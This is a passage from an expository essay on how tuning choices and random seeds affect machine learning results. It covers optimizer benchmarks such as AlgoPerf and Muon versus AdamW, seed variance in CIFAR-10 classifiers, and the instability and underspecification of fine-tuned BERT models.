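Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is biased and offered an unbiased alternative. With 50 trials, for example, the estimate of the expected best score out of 50 gives the highest observed score a weight of only 64%, so it is too low on average. But Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. They link this to the biased estimators' lower variance. The correction matters little for the comparison above, where the two budgets differ by a factor of ten.

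### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), the charge was that the field relied more and more on effective but poorly understood tricks.

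Optimization was central to the complaint. A forum post, *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017), quotes Rahimi: "We're applying brittle optimization techniques to loss surfaces we don't understand." He gave the example of a tiny two-layer network without nonlinear functions, learning a relationship that was far steeper in some directions than in others. Gradient descent progressed quickly and then almost stopped, much like the second weight in the example at the start of this section. An older method that uses curvature solved the problem. He also described a team whose training broke after someone changed how a software library rounded numbers.

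Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied that the charge was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that understanding is good but wrote that inventing new methods and tricks is also an important goal. He added that engineering has almost always come before the theory that explains it, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He compared using only methods that have a theory to looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

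LeCun is right that a method can be useful before anybody can explain it. Adam trained good networks while researchers were still arguing about whether it generalized worse than SGD. Waiting for a theory before using it would have meant doing without a useful optimizer.

But his argument doesn't excuse bad comparisons. Steam engine builders could at least measure which engine burned less coal, whereas optimizer researchers published rankings that reversed when someone tuned one more hyperparameter. Choi and colleagues' evidence supports Rahimi's complaint that techniques were brittle and poorly understood. It gives less support to his emphasis on theory, because the algebra was elementary and the main fault was tuning too few settings in the experiment.

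Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed better experiments too, including ablations and simple sanity tests, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. These would have helped with PPO, whose parts had unknown effects, but would not have settled the dispute over Adam, because everyone kept ε and hardly anyone varied it.

### A competition with tuning in the rules

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes tuning in what it tests. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) describes the first competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. A submission must train eight networks, including image classifiers, a translation model and speech recognizers, to a fixed validation score as fast as possible on the same hardware.

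Under the external tuning rules, each submission includes a range for every hyperparameter, which must be the same for all tasks. The organizers draw five settings from these ranges, train with each, and record the time of the fastest run that reaches the target. They repeat this five times and take the median. Under the self-tuning rules, each study has only one run, and any tuning the method does counts as training time. Choi and colleagues had struggled to choose fair ranges for other people's optimizers. Here submitters choose their own, so a poor choice hurts their own results.

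Distributed Shampoo won the first contest. On average it was about 28% faster than the baseline, a well-tuned relative of Adam. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, while Shampoo multiplies a layer's gradients by matrices, so it can also correct for steepness along combinations of weights. Schedule-Free AdamW, a version of Adam, won under the self-tuning rules. It was about 8% faster than its baseline and was the only submission to beat it.

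The first result is good evidence that Shampoo's lead doesn't come from extra tuning. Its win over the other submissions is less clear, since it was only about 2% faster than the second-placed one and fastest on just two of the eight tasks. It won because it trained most tasks reliably. The 28% figure also depends on the organizers' decision to count methods that failed to reach the target as finishing at the time limit, which makes those methods look faster than they are.

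Even so, it was hard to separate the methods' performance from that of their code. JAX and PyTorch, the two frameworks that submissions could use, draw a layer's starting weights from different distributions by default, and their speeds could differ by up to 60% before the organizers improved the code. Scoring everything took about 49,000 hours on eight-processor machines, or more than five years on one machine. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports the newest results, which are for self-tuning methods, and examines how the ranking shifts when the score counts training steps instead of time.

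### Muon against AdamW

Muon, an optimizer from 2024, has become the main alternative to AdamW, the version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step. Muon treats the update to the weights between two layers as a matrix M, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of the update in each. It replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, so the update has about the same strength in every direction. Neither optimizer is a special case of the other, so we can't tell from their formulas alone which will perform better.

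Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon and AdamW on small language models and image classifiers. They tried 23 settings per optimizer on each task and ran the best setting with five seeds. Given the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. Given the same training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language by 3 to 7%, because Muon's updates took more than half of the training time in the code they used. Faster code would change the equal-time comparison, and they warn against applying the timing results to large models.

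The tuning budget also matters. Akhtar and colleagues estimated how much worse a researcher would do by trying only some of the 23 settings instead of all of them.

| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

At equal data, Muon's advantage on language was only 3.25% and 4.46%, measured by average loss over training. If the shortfalls were the same on every task, a researcher who tried one random setting of each optimizer would find AdamW ahead on language by 1 to 2%, while one who tried five would find Muon ahead. This calculation is rough because the shortfalls come from shorter, single-seed tuning runs and depend on the choice of 23 settings.

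Larger studies mostly favor Muon. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that Muon's pretraining loss was 0.03 to 0.20 lower than AdamW's in models with 60 million weights, which corresponds to a perplexity 3% to 18% lower. The researchers tuned the learning rates separately for each model size and amount of data. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA, reports that Muon and SOAP, another matrix-based method, consistently beat AdamW on models with billions of weights.

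The size of the gain is less certain. Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the speedup of matrix-based methods over AdamW fell from 1.4 times in models with 100 million weights to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse during a run as the learning rate falls, so a comparison that stops early may rank them wrongly. When they tested Muon on a model with 130 million weights, changing one setting of the learning-rate schedule from 0.8 to 0.2 raised the loss from 3.296 to 3.334. That increase is about as large as the smallest of Muon's gains over AdamW above, though the two experiments used different models and data.

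### What people knew about their optimizers

Researchers knew that the learning rate matters, and nearly all of them tuned it, but many were mistaken about the effect of ε. Choi and colleagues list many papers that left ε at its default and several that didn't report its value, while the documentation of a popular software library described it as a small constant for numerical stability. Some engineers who built networks knew that ε matters, but many people who compared optimizers did not. By 2016, the team behind one well-known image classifier had set RMSProp's ε to 1, ten orders of magnitude above the usual default.

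As a result, they wrongly blamed Adam's update rule for a deficit that disappeared once they tuned more of its hyperparameters. As with PPO's clip, the mathematics needed to catch the mistake was already available. Anyone could have seen from the update rule that a large ε turns Adam into momentum, and asked how a more general method could perform worse than its special case.

Gains from the newer optimizers can be attributed to the algorithms more confidently, because AlgoPerf and the recent Muon studies control the tuning that earlier comparisons left uneven. They give good reason to think that the matrix-based update itself improves on Adam. But Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge that a competition measures how well an algorithm trains and can't explain why. Researchers also still can't predict from the update rule how large the gain will be on a new task.

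## Image classifiers: why changing one bit changes the trained network

Image classifiers are well suited to studying how training runs differ by chance when the setup stays fixed, because small ones need little enough compute to train thousands of times. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

### Four sources with the same spread

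Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, gave each source of randomness its own seed, except hardware rounding, which has none. To measure a seeded source, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that seed. To measure rounding, they switched cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations, between its deterministic and nondeterministic modes. The deterministic mode runs about 15% slower. The networks had 14 layers, trained for 500 epochs and reached about 90% accuracy.

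| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The standard deviations are uncertain by about 0.02, so the differences between the rows mean little. If the first four sources were independent and additive, their combined standard deviation would be 0.47, not 0.26. The table contradicts what Summers and Dinneen describe as conventional wisdom, that the starting weights cause most of the variation. In one of their tests, rounding changed the output of a single operation by only about 0.003%, yet it produced as much spread as drawing all the starting weights again. Melis and colleagues had earlier seen almost the same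 thing in LSTMs.

The last column shows that networks with similar accuracy can behave differently. Two networks that are each right about 90% of the time give different labels to about one image in ten.

### The one-bit experiment

To explain the table, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce the same spread. They fixed every seed, made the hardware deterministic and trained a network. Then they trained it again after moving one randomly chosen weight in the first layer to the next value that a 32-bit number can hold, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

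The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one epoch and by 2.33 points after two. After three epochs, one network scored 41.27% and the other 30.85%. By the end of training the scores were close again, at 90.12% and 90.0%. Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a different weight each time. The last row of the table shows the results.

This explains why the effects of different sources of variation don't add together. Any source that changes the weights, however slightly, sets off the same divergence and produces nearly the full spread by itself, so a second source adds almost nothing.

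Keller Jordan replicated the result in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* by multiplying one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short runs, changing the weight produced 7.0–7.5% disagreement and changing the seed about 8.5%, so the divergence takes time to develop fully. The effect is also weaker on some tasks, such as classifying the handwritten digits in MNIST, where Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes produced only about half as much disagreement as all sources of randomness combined.

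### How a tiny difference grows

An example with one weight shows how this can happen. The loss (w² − 1)²/4 has two minima, at w = 1 and w = −1, and a local maximum between them at w = 0. Its gradient is w³ − w. Near w = 0 the w³ term is negligible, so each step of gradient descent multiplies w by about (1 + η), where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and two runs start at 10⁻¹⁰ and −10⁻¹⁰, each step moves them about 10% further apart, and after about 220 steps they are at 0.1 and −0.1. One then settles at 1 and the other at −1, both with a loss of zero.

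The quadratic loss in the first section, ½cw², has only one valley. Each step multiplies the gap between two runs by (1 − ηc), so the gap shrinks whenever training converges. A linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, behaves the same way. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in such a model, no test predictions changed. When they added one fully connected hidden layer, one-bit changes gave a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

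Nobody has traced how the difference grows through all the weights of a real network. Summers and Dinneen call their evidence largely empirical and ask for a better theory. They did rule out the explanation that only the start of training is sensitive. When they trained networks identically for 50 epochs before introducing randomness, the final spread was nearly as large as with randomness from the start, and it shrank gradually as they introduced the randomness later.

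They also tried to stop the divergence. Clipping large gradients or changing the learning rate, the number of epochs or the optimizer had little or no effect. Averaging predictions reduced their measures of variability by 61% on average. They averaged over five snapshots from a single run, each taken when the learning rate had fallen to zero, and over flipped and shifted copies of each test image. This doesn't lengthen training, though it takes more computation at test time. The underlying runs still diverge, but their differences partly cancel in the average.

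### Hardware rounding and deterministic training

Hardware rounding varies because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang et al., 2022) compared hardware and software noise with the randomness that training recipes include by design. The experiment trained an 18-layer network on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, ten times in each condition. On one type of processor, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.28 percentage points with only hardware and software noise, 0.14 with only the designed randomness, and 0.25 with both. With ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so these figures don't rank the sources. But they agree with the one-bit experiment, and Zhuang and colleagues conclude that removing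 only some of the noise is hardly worth the effort.

Overall accuracy varied little, but accuracy on individual classes varied much more. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the noise disproportionately affected results for men and older people, the groups with the fewest examples of the attribute the network was learning to detect. Men with that attribute made up 0.8% of the data.

Zhuang and colleagues found that making training fully deterministic added up to 746% to the training time, making it about eight and a half times as long, though the slowdown depended heavily on the network and the processor. More recent work has reduced the slowdown for some operations. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a method that fixes the order of additions and reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. It also reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4,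 a large language model, is deterministic from end to end.

Repeating a run exactly on a different type of machine is harder. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the matrix-multiplication units on NVIDIA processors add numbers in hardware-specific ways, so following the usual arithmetic standard doesn't guarantee identical results. *Verde* (2025) presents a library that controls the order of operations across different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) comes with software that uses ordinary processors, including those in Apple computers, to audit any step of the model's pretraining run.

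Repeating a training run exactly helps an engineer find a bug or an auditor check that a company trained a model as it claimed. It does not reduce the variation across seeds, and it barely improves comparisons between recipes. Suppose an engineer keeps the seed and raises the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.101. This changes the weights by far more than one bit at the first step, so after a long run the networks trained at the two rates will probably differ about as much as two networks with different seeds. She needs several seeds to measure the new learning rate's average effect.

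Fixing one seed can also give false confidence. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, examined 85 recent papers on language processing and found that more than half used seeds in risky ways, such as fixing a single seed and assuming that alone made the result replicable.

### Lucky seeds and published gains

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) tried 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 with a small network that trained in 30 seconds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83% across seeds. He notes that many people in computer vision would consider a gap of 1.82 points significant enough to publish.

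The seeds Picard calls "black swans" are about as extreme as one should expect. The largest and smallest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution typically lie 7.7 standard deviations apart, or 1.77 points here. Anyone who knew the standard deviation could have predicted the gap without running the other seeds.

His concern about how people search for good results is stronger. Computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and most teams adjust their models many times before submitting. Even an adjustment with no real effect gives a team another chance to get a high score by luck, and reviewers favor higher scores. He also trained only the last layer of three pretrained networks from scratch, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Over 50 seeds, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points and the gap between the best and worst seeds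 was about 0.5 points, which is still enough to support a claim of progress.

Seeds account for only part of the uncertainty. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* covered five tasks, from image classification to predicting how molecules bind, and varied each source of randomness 200 times. The random choice of examples for the training and test sets caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the variance between 20 independent hyperparameter searches was about the same as that from starting weights.

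The resulting noise was about the size of a typical published improvement. In simulations based on these measurements, comparing one run of each method produced a false winner about 10% of the time when the methods were equally good, and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter. The researchers recommend estimating how often one method beats the other across paired runs, and accepting the new method only if the evidence rules out a tie and is consistent with the new method winning at least 75% of the time. With 50 runs, this test missed about 30% of the improvements that mattered and produced a false winner about 5% of the time.

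### Training as a roll of the dice

The one-bit experiment suggests a serious objection to the argument that sensitivity shows shallow understanding. Nobody can predict how a die will land, because tiny differences in the throw grow into different results, but everyone knows that each face comes up one time in six. If training is chaotic in the same way, failing to predict a single run doesn't show a lack of understanding, because people can still know the distribution of results, which is all there is to know.

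Jordan's work is the best evidence for this view. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) cites his paper under an earlier title, in which he called variance between runs "harmless and inevitable". He trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time. Its average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. To see whether those seeds were better, he split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so a researcher who picked the best seed would have gained almost nothing on new images.

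The accuracy of these networks has a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points on the test set. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images, so most of the spread comes from the test set being finite. Each network gets different hard images right, and the errors on different images are nearly independent.

He also derived the size of the spread. Suppose the task has two classes, and a fraction q of the trained networks label some image positive. The networks are calibrated if, among all images with the same q, a fraction q really are positive. The average error on these images is then

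q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The first term covers positive images that networks label negative, and the second covers the reverse. For any one image, whether a network errs is a yes-or-no outcome with variance q(1 − q), exactly half the average error. If the errors are independent, the variance of the error rate on a test set of n images is therefore

variance ≈ (average error rate) / 2n

For 10,000 images and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan tested it on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it accounted for 99.6% of the variation in spread between tasks. An engineer can use the formula to estimate the spread from a single run.

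### What the objection does not excuse

Being unable to predict which seed will win is not a sign of ignorance about training, because for long runs on ordinary test images there is almost nothing about the winning seed to understand. Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better doesn't follow from the spread in accuracy across seeds staying constant late in training, because independent errors would produce the same pattern.

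But knowing that training is random does not tell researchers how much the results vary, and they don't understand the randomness if they ignore how much it matters. Those who published gains from single runs needed to know the spread, and many of their papers came out before Jordan's formula. The variance is harmless when choosing a seed, but it matters when comparing recipes. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, detecting a true gain of 0.2 points takes about nine runs per method by the sample-size formula for reinforcement learning, and a single run of each would usually miss it.

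The choice of seed sometimes matters too. Jordan found that after only 4 epochs the networks' underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52 points, so some of those networks really were better than others. After full training on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on a test set of sketches, which differ from the training images. He doesn't know why runs differ more on unfamiliar images. The seed matters even more in reinforcement learning, where some runs of PPO fail outright.

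The dice comparison is weakest on the question of how changing a training recipe affects the results. Changing a recipe is like filing down one corner of a fair die, and knowing the original odds doesn't tell anyone how the filed die will roll. When PPO collapsed with a larger policy network, and when the LSTM improved after tuning, the average changed by far more than the spread between seeds. Chaos doesn't explain either change, and it did not prevent anyone from predicting them.

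Deliberate changes to training can also alter how much results vary between runs. Jordan tested two versions of his CIFAR-10 recipe, one without data augmentation and one trained on only 20% of the images. Both averaged about 87.5% accuracy, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation. He reports that the mechanism is not yet clear.

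## Fine-tuned language models: equal scores, different behaviour

Jordan's image classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs but differed more on sketches. Language models trained with one recipe can differ far more than that on unfamiliar sentences, even when they score within about a point of each other on the usual test. Much of the evidence comes from BERT, a Google transformer small enough for researchers to fine-tune hundreds of times.

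### 2,100 copies of one model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge amount of unlabelled text. BERT, for example, learned to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia articles and books. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The engineer adds a final layer that turns BERT's output into a label. This layer starts with random weights, while the rest of the network starts with the pretrained ones.

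The larger version of BERT has 340 million weights, and the new layer for a yes-or-no task has only 2,048. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned it 2,100 times on four such tasks, changing only the new layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The table gives validation scores out of 100. (The grammar score is a correlation, so guessing scores 0.)

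| Task | Training examples | Runs | Standard deviation | Best run | Earlier published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 625 | 6.9 | 77.3 | 70.0, 70.4 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 3,700 | 625 | 6.1 | 91.4 | 90.7, 88.0 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,600 | 625 | 10.1 | 67.6 | 62.1, 60.6 |
| Is the film review positive? (SST) | 67,000 | 225 | 0.28 | 95.1 | 92.5, 93.2 |

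Varying either source of randomness alone produced nearly all of the spread, as in the image classifiers. But on the three smaller tasks, much of the spread came from failed runs, which did little better than always predicting the most common label.

The best runs' validation scores overstate how good those runs are. On RTE, the best of 625 runs beat the earlier results by about 7 points, but the validation set had only 277 examples. For equally good networks with a 25% error rate, Jordan's formula from the previous section gives a standard deviation in accuracy of about 2 points on a set this size. The best of 625 would typically be about three standard deviations, or 6 points, above the average, so luck with the validation set could account for most of the improvement.

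Dodge and colleagues also argue that some seeds are better than others. For each task and each source of randomness, they compared the seeds with the best and worst average scores and found a significant difference every time. This test is too lenient, because 25 seeds form 300 pairs and the most extreme pair will usually differ significantly by chance. Multiplying each p-value by the number of pairs leaves only two of the eight results significant. Still, one set of starting weights ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth, which would be surprising if the starting weights made no difference.

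*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* provides better evidence. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC. For the smaller BERT, the seeds that did best on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. He estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar sentences, the standard deviation across seeds would be 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. So the seed hardly matters for the smaller model, but some runs of the larger model really are worse than others.

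An engineer can spot most of the bad runs early. Dodge and colleagues found that scores partway through the first epoch largely predicted the final ranking on the three smaller tasks. The best plan they found for MRPC, given enough computing time for 20 full runs, was to start 41 runs and continue only the 11 most promising after 30% of training.

### Why the runs failed

Many researchers had blamed the failures on the small datasets, and some had suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* and rejected them.

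To test the effect of dataset size, they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and fine-tuned the larger BERT with 25 seeds on each. Many more runs failed with the usual three epochs, but three epochs on a smaller dataset also contain fewer training steps. When they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, no runs failed on two tasks and one failed on the third. The failures therefore depended on the number of steps, not the number of examples.

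To test forgetting, they compared three failed and three successful runs on RTE. The failed models had become worse at filling in hidden words, and they had not learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving both labels a probability of one half. Since these models never learned the new task, learning it can't have caused the forgetting, so the forgetting was a result of the failure and not its cause.

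In a failed run, the gradients in BERT's lower layers were close to zero, and only the top layers kept changing. Mosbach and colleagues linked this partly to a missing correction in the standard fine-tuning recipe. Because Adam's running averages start at zero, the average of the squared gradients takes about a thousand steps to reach a realistic value, while the average of the gradients takes about ten. Early in training the denominator is therefore much too small and the steps are too long. Adam's inventors had included a correction that multiplies the learning rate at step t by

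√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

With the usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this factor is 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. BERT's developers left it out. A fine-tuning run on RTE lasts only about 470 steps, so the omission affects the whole run, making steps more than six times too large at step 10 and about 1.6 times too large at the end. The recipe included warm-up, but adding the correction still made training more stable.

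The researchers restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of 3. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 25 seeds.

| Task | Original recipe | Mixout | Corrected recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 65.3 ± 7.9 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 87.8 ± 3.8 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 51.9 ± 20.9 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

The paper that introduced Mixout attributes the method's stability to preventing forgetting. Mixout raised the average scores, but it reduced the spread only a little on two tasks and increased it on RTE. The standard deviations also understate the improvement on RTE. The original recipe averaged 50.9 there, below the 53 scored by always giving the most common label, so it must have failed on many seeds, and a recipe that failed on every seed would have almost no spread.

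Mosbach and colleagues attribute the remaining spread to differences in how well the models generalize. On RTE, though, most of the spread may be noise from the small validation set. Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points for a 33% error rate on 278 examples, close to the measured 2.7.

This is good evidence of understanding, because the researchers used their explanation to remove most of the failures. The explanation also transfers to some extent, since they saw the same vanishing gradients in RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT. Like the correction, training for longer with a smaller learning rate made fine-tuning much more stable.

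### A hundred models and one shortcut

A fine-tuning procedure that succeeds on every run can still produce models that behave differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller, more stable BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model predicts whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. As in the experiments by Dodge and colleagues, only the new layer's starting weights and the data order varied between runs.

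All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples. They also mostly agreed on individual examples. The models were unanimously right on 66% of the examples and unanimously wrong on 5%, and pairs of models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentences that expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. This often works on MNLI but fails when word order matters. The table shows the 100 models' scores on sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

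| Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
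| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy over all five types ranged from 5% to 55%. The models behaved much more alike on the other categories in HANS, and every model scored at least 93% on each category where the shortcut gave the right answer.

The size of the test can't explain these ranges. On the swapped sentences in the first row, the standard deviation between models was 17 points. If each model's errors on different sentences were independent, the spread would be that wide only on a test of about five sentences, and HANS has far more. Each model therefore tends to get sentences of the same kind right or wrong together, unlike Jordan's image classifiers, whose errors were nearly independent.

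McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that fit the training data equally well, and that the seed decides which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 models by which valley of the loss they lie in, and got essentially the same two groups as when they sorted them by reliance on the shortcut. These two groups resemble the two valleys in the previous section's one-weight example.

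Earlier studies of BERT's grasp of language had mostly used one fine-tuned copy and never more than ten. A researcher with only one of these 100 models could have concluded that BERT can't tell a subject from an object or that it often can, depending on whether they happened to get the worst model or the best.

### What the test score leaves open

McCoy and colleagues had started every model from the same pretrained weights, and they guessed that the models would vary even more if pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained the larger BERT with five different seeds. They then fine-tuned each of the five pretrained models 20 times per task, which gave 100 models per task.

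A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. A system of equations with more unknowns than equations is underspecified in the same sense, because many solutions can satisfy it. Underspecification in training is a problem when the models behave differently on other kinds of examples.

A model can also fail because its training data contain a misleading pattern. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Any model trained well on those pictures should learn to use the ink, so a second run would make the same mistake. If training is underspecified, however, runs of the same recipe make different mistakes. Rerunning a recipe with new seeds therefore helps to tell the two problems apart, as long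 as the researcher tests the behaviour in question.

D'Amour and colleagues found differences of this kind in gender stereotypes about jobs. On a sentence-similarity task, they checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for many other jobs. They then measured how closely these associations followed the actual percentage of women in each job. A correlation of 0 would mean the two were unrelated.

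| Task | Task score over 100 models | Correlation with the share of women in each job |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Finding what a pronoun refers to | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

A model's task score was at most weakly related to how closely it followed the stereotype. The rank correlation was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns, and neither is clearly different from zero. On the pronoun task, models that shared a pretraining seed tended to follow the stereotype to a similar degree. Fine-tuning one set of pretrained weights many times would therefore show only part of the variation.

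On MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4%, but, as in McCoy and colleagues' experiment, they differed widely on tests built to expose shortcuts. The five pretrained models also differed by 3.35 points on a benchmark of stereotypes. That is more than the spread among the six best models on its public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data.

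Five pretraining seeds are too few to estimate the range reliably. Some apparent differences between models are also noise from small samples. In a separate test of ten skin-disease classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues found that accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation was significantly larger than chance for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03).

### Larger models and a few seeds

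BERT is small by current standards, and nobody fine-tunes a large model hundreds of times to see how the results vary. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because of the cost. Most of the evidence about these models therefore comes from three to five runs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. They tested the effect of the seed by running the same recipe with three seeds on a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which has about 36 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion for each token. They kept the original weights fixed and trained LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the network.

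| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, which was more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and this invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They had predicted in writing that training on the quarter of the examples with the best-structured reasoning would beat training on a random quarter by more than 2 points, but it scored 0.5 points higher.

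Other properties barely changed with the seed. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, with a median length of 132 to 152 words, compared with 1,010 words before fine-tuning. The length is better evidence of this stability, because a typical answer's reasoning was already entirely in Greek letters and their share could not rise further. A single run would have been enough to find that fine-tuning shortens the reasoning, but not to find a 3-point gain in accuracy.

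The estimate of the spread is very uncertain. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7. If the true standard deviation is 4.4, the researchers would need 11 runs of each recipe to have a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point effect, the largest seen in a single comparison. They would need 3 runs of each if it is 2.3, and about 400 if it is 27.7.

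One effect of the training recipe did remain. Models trained only on examples with reasoning scored 6.9 points higher on average than models that also trained on ordinary conversations in a second phase (15 separately trained models, p = 0.0008). However, the models had also trained on different versions of the data, and a test that allows for this gave p = 0.125. That test could not have given a p-value below 0.06, so its result is inconclusive.

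Some of the variation in score may also come from differences in how reliably the models follow instructions. The model trained with the lowest-scoring seed left out the final answer line most often. A model that reasons correctly but omits that line can lose the point, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos report the share of missing lines alongside accuracy.

### Training methods and their spread

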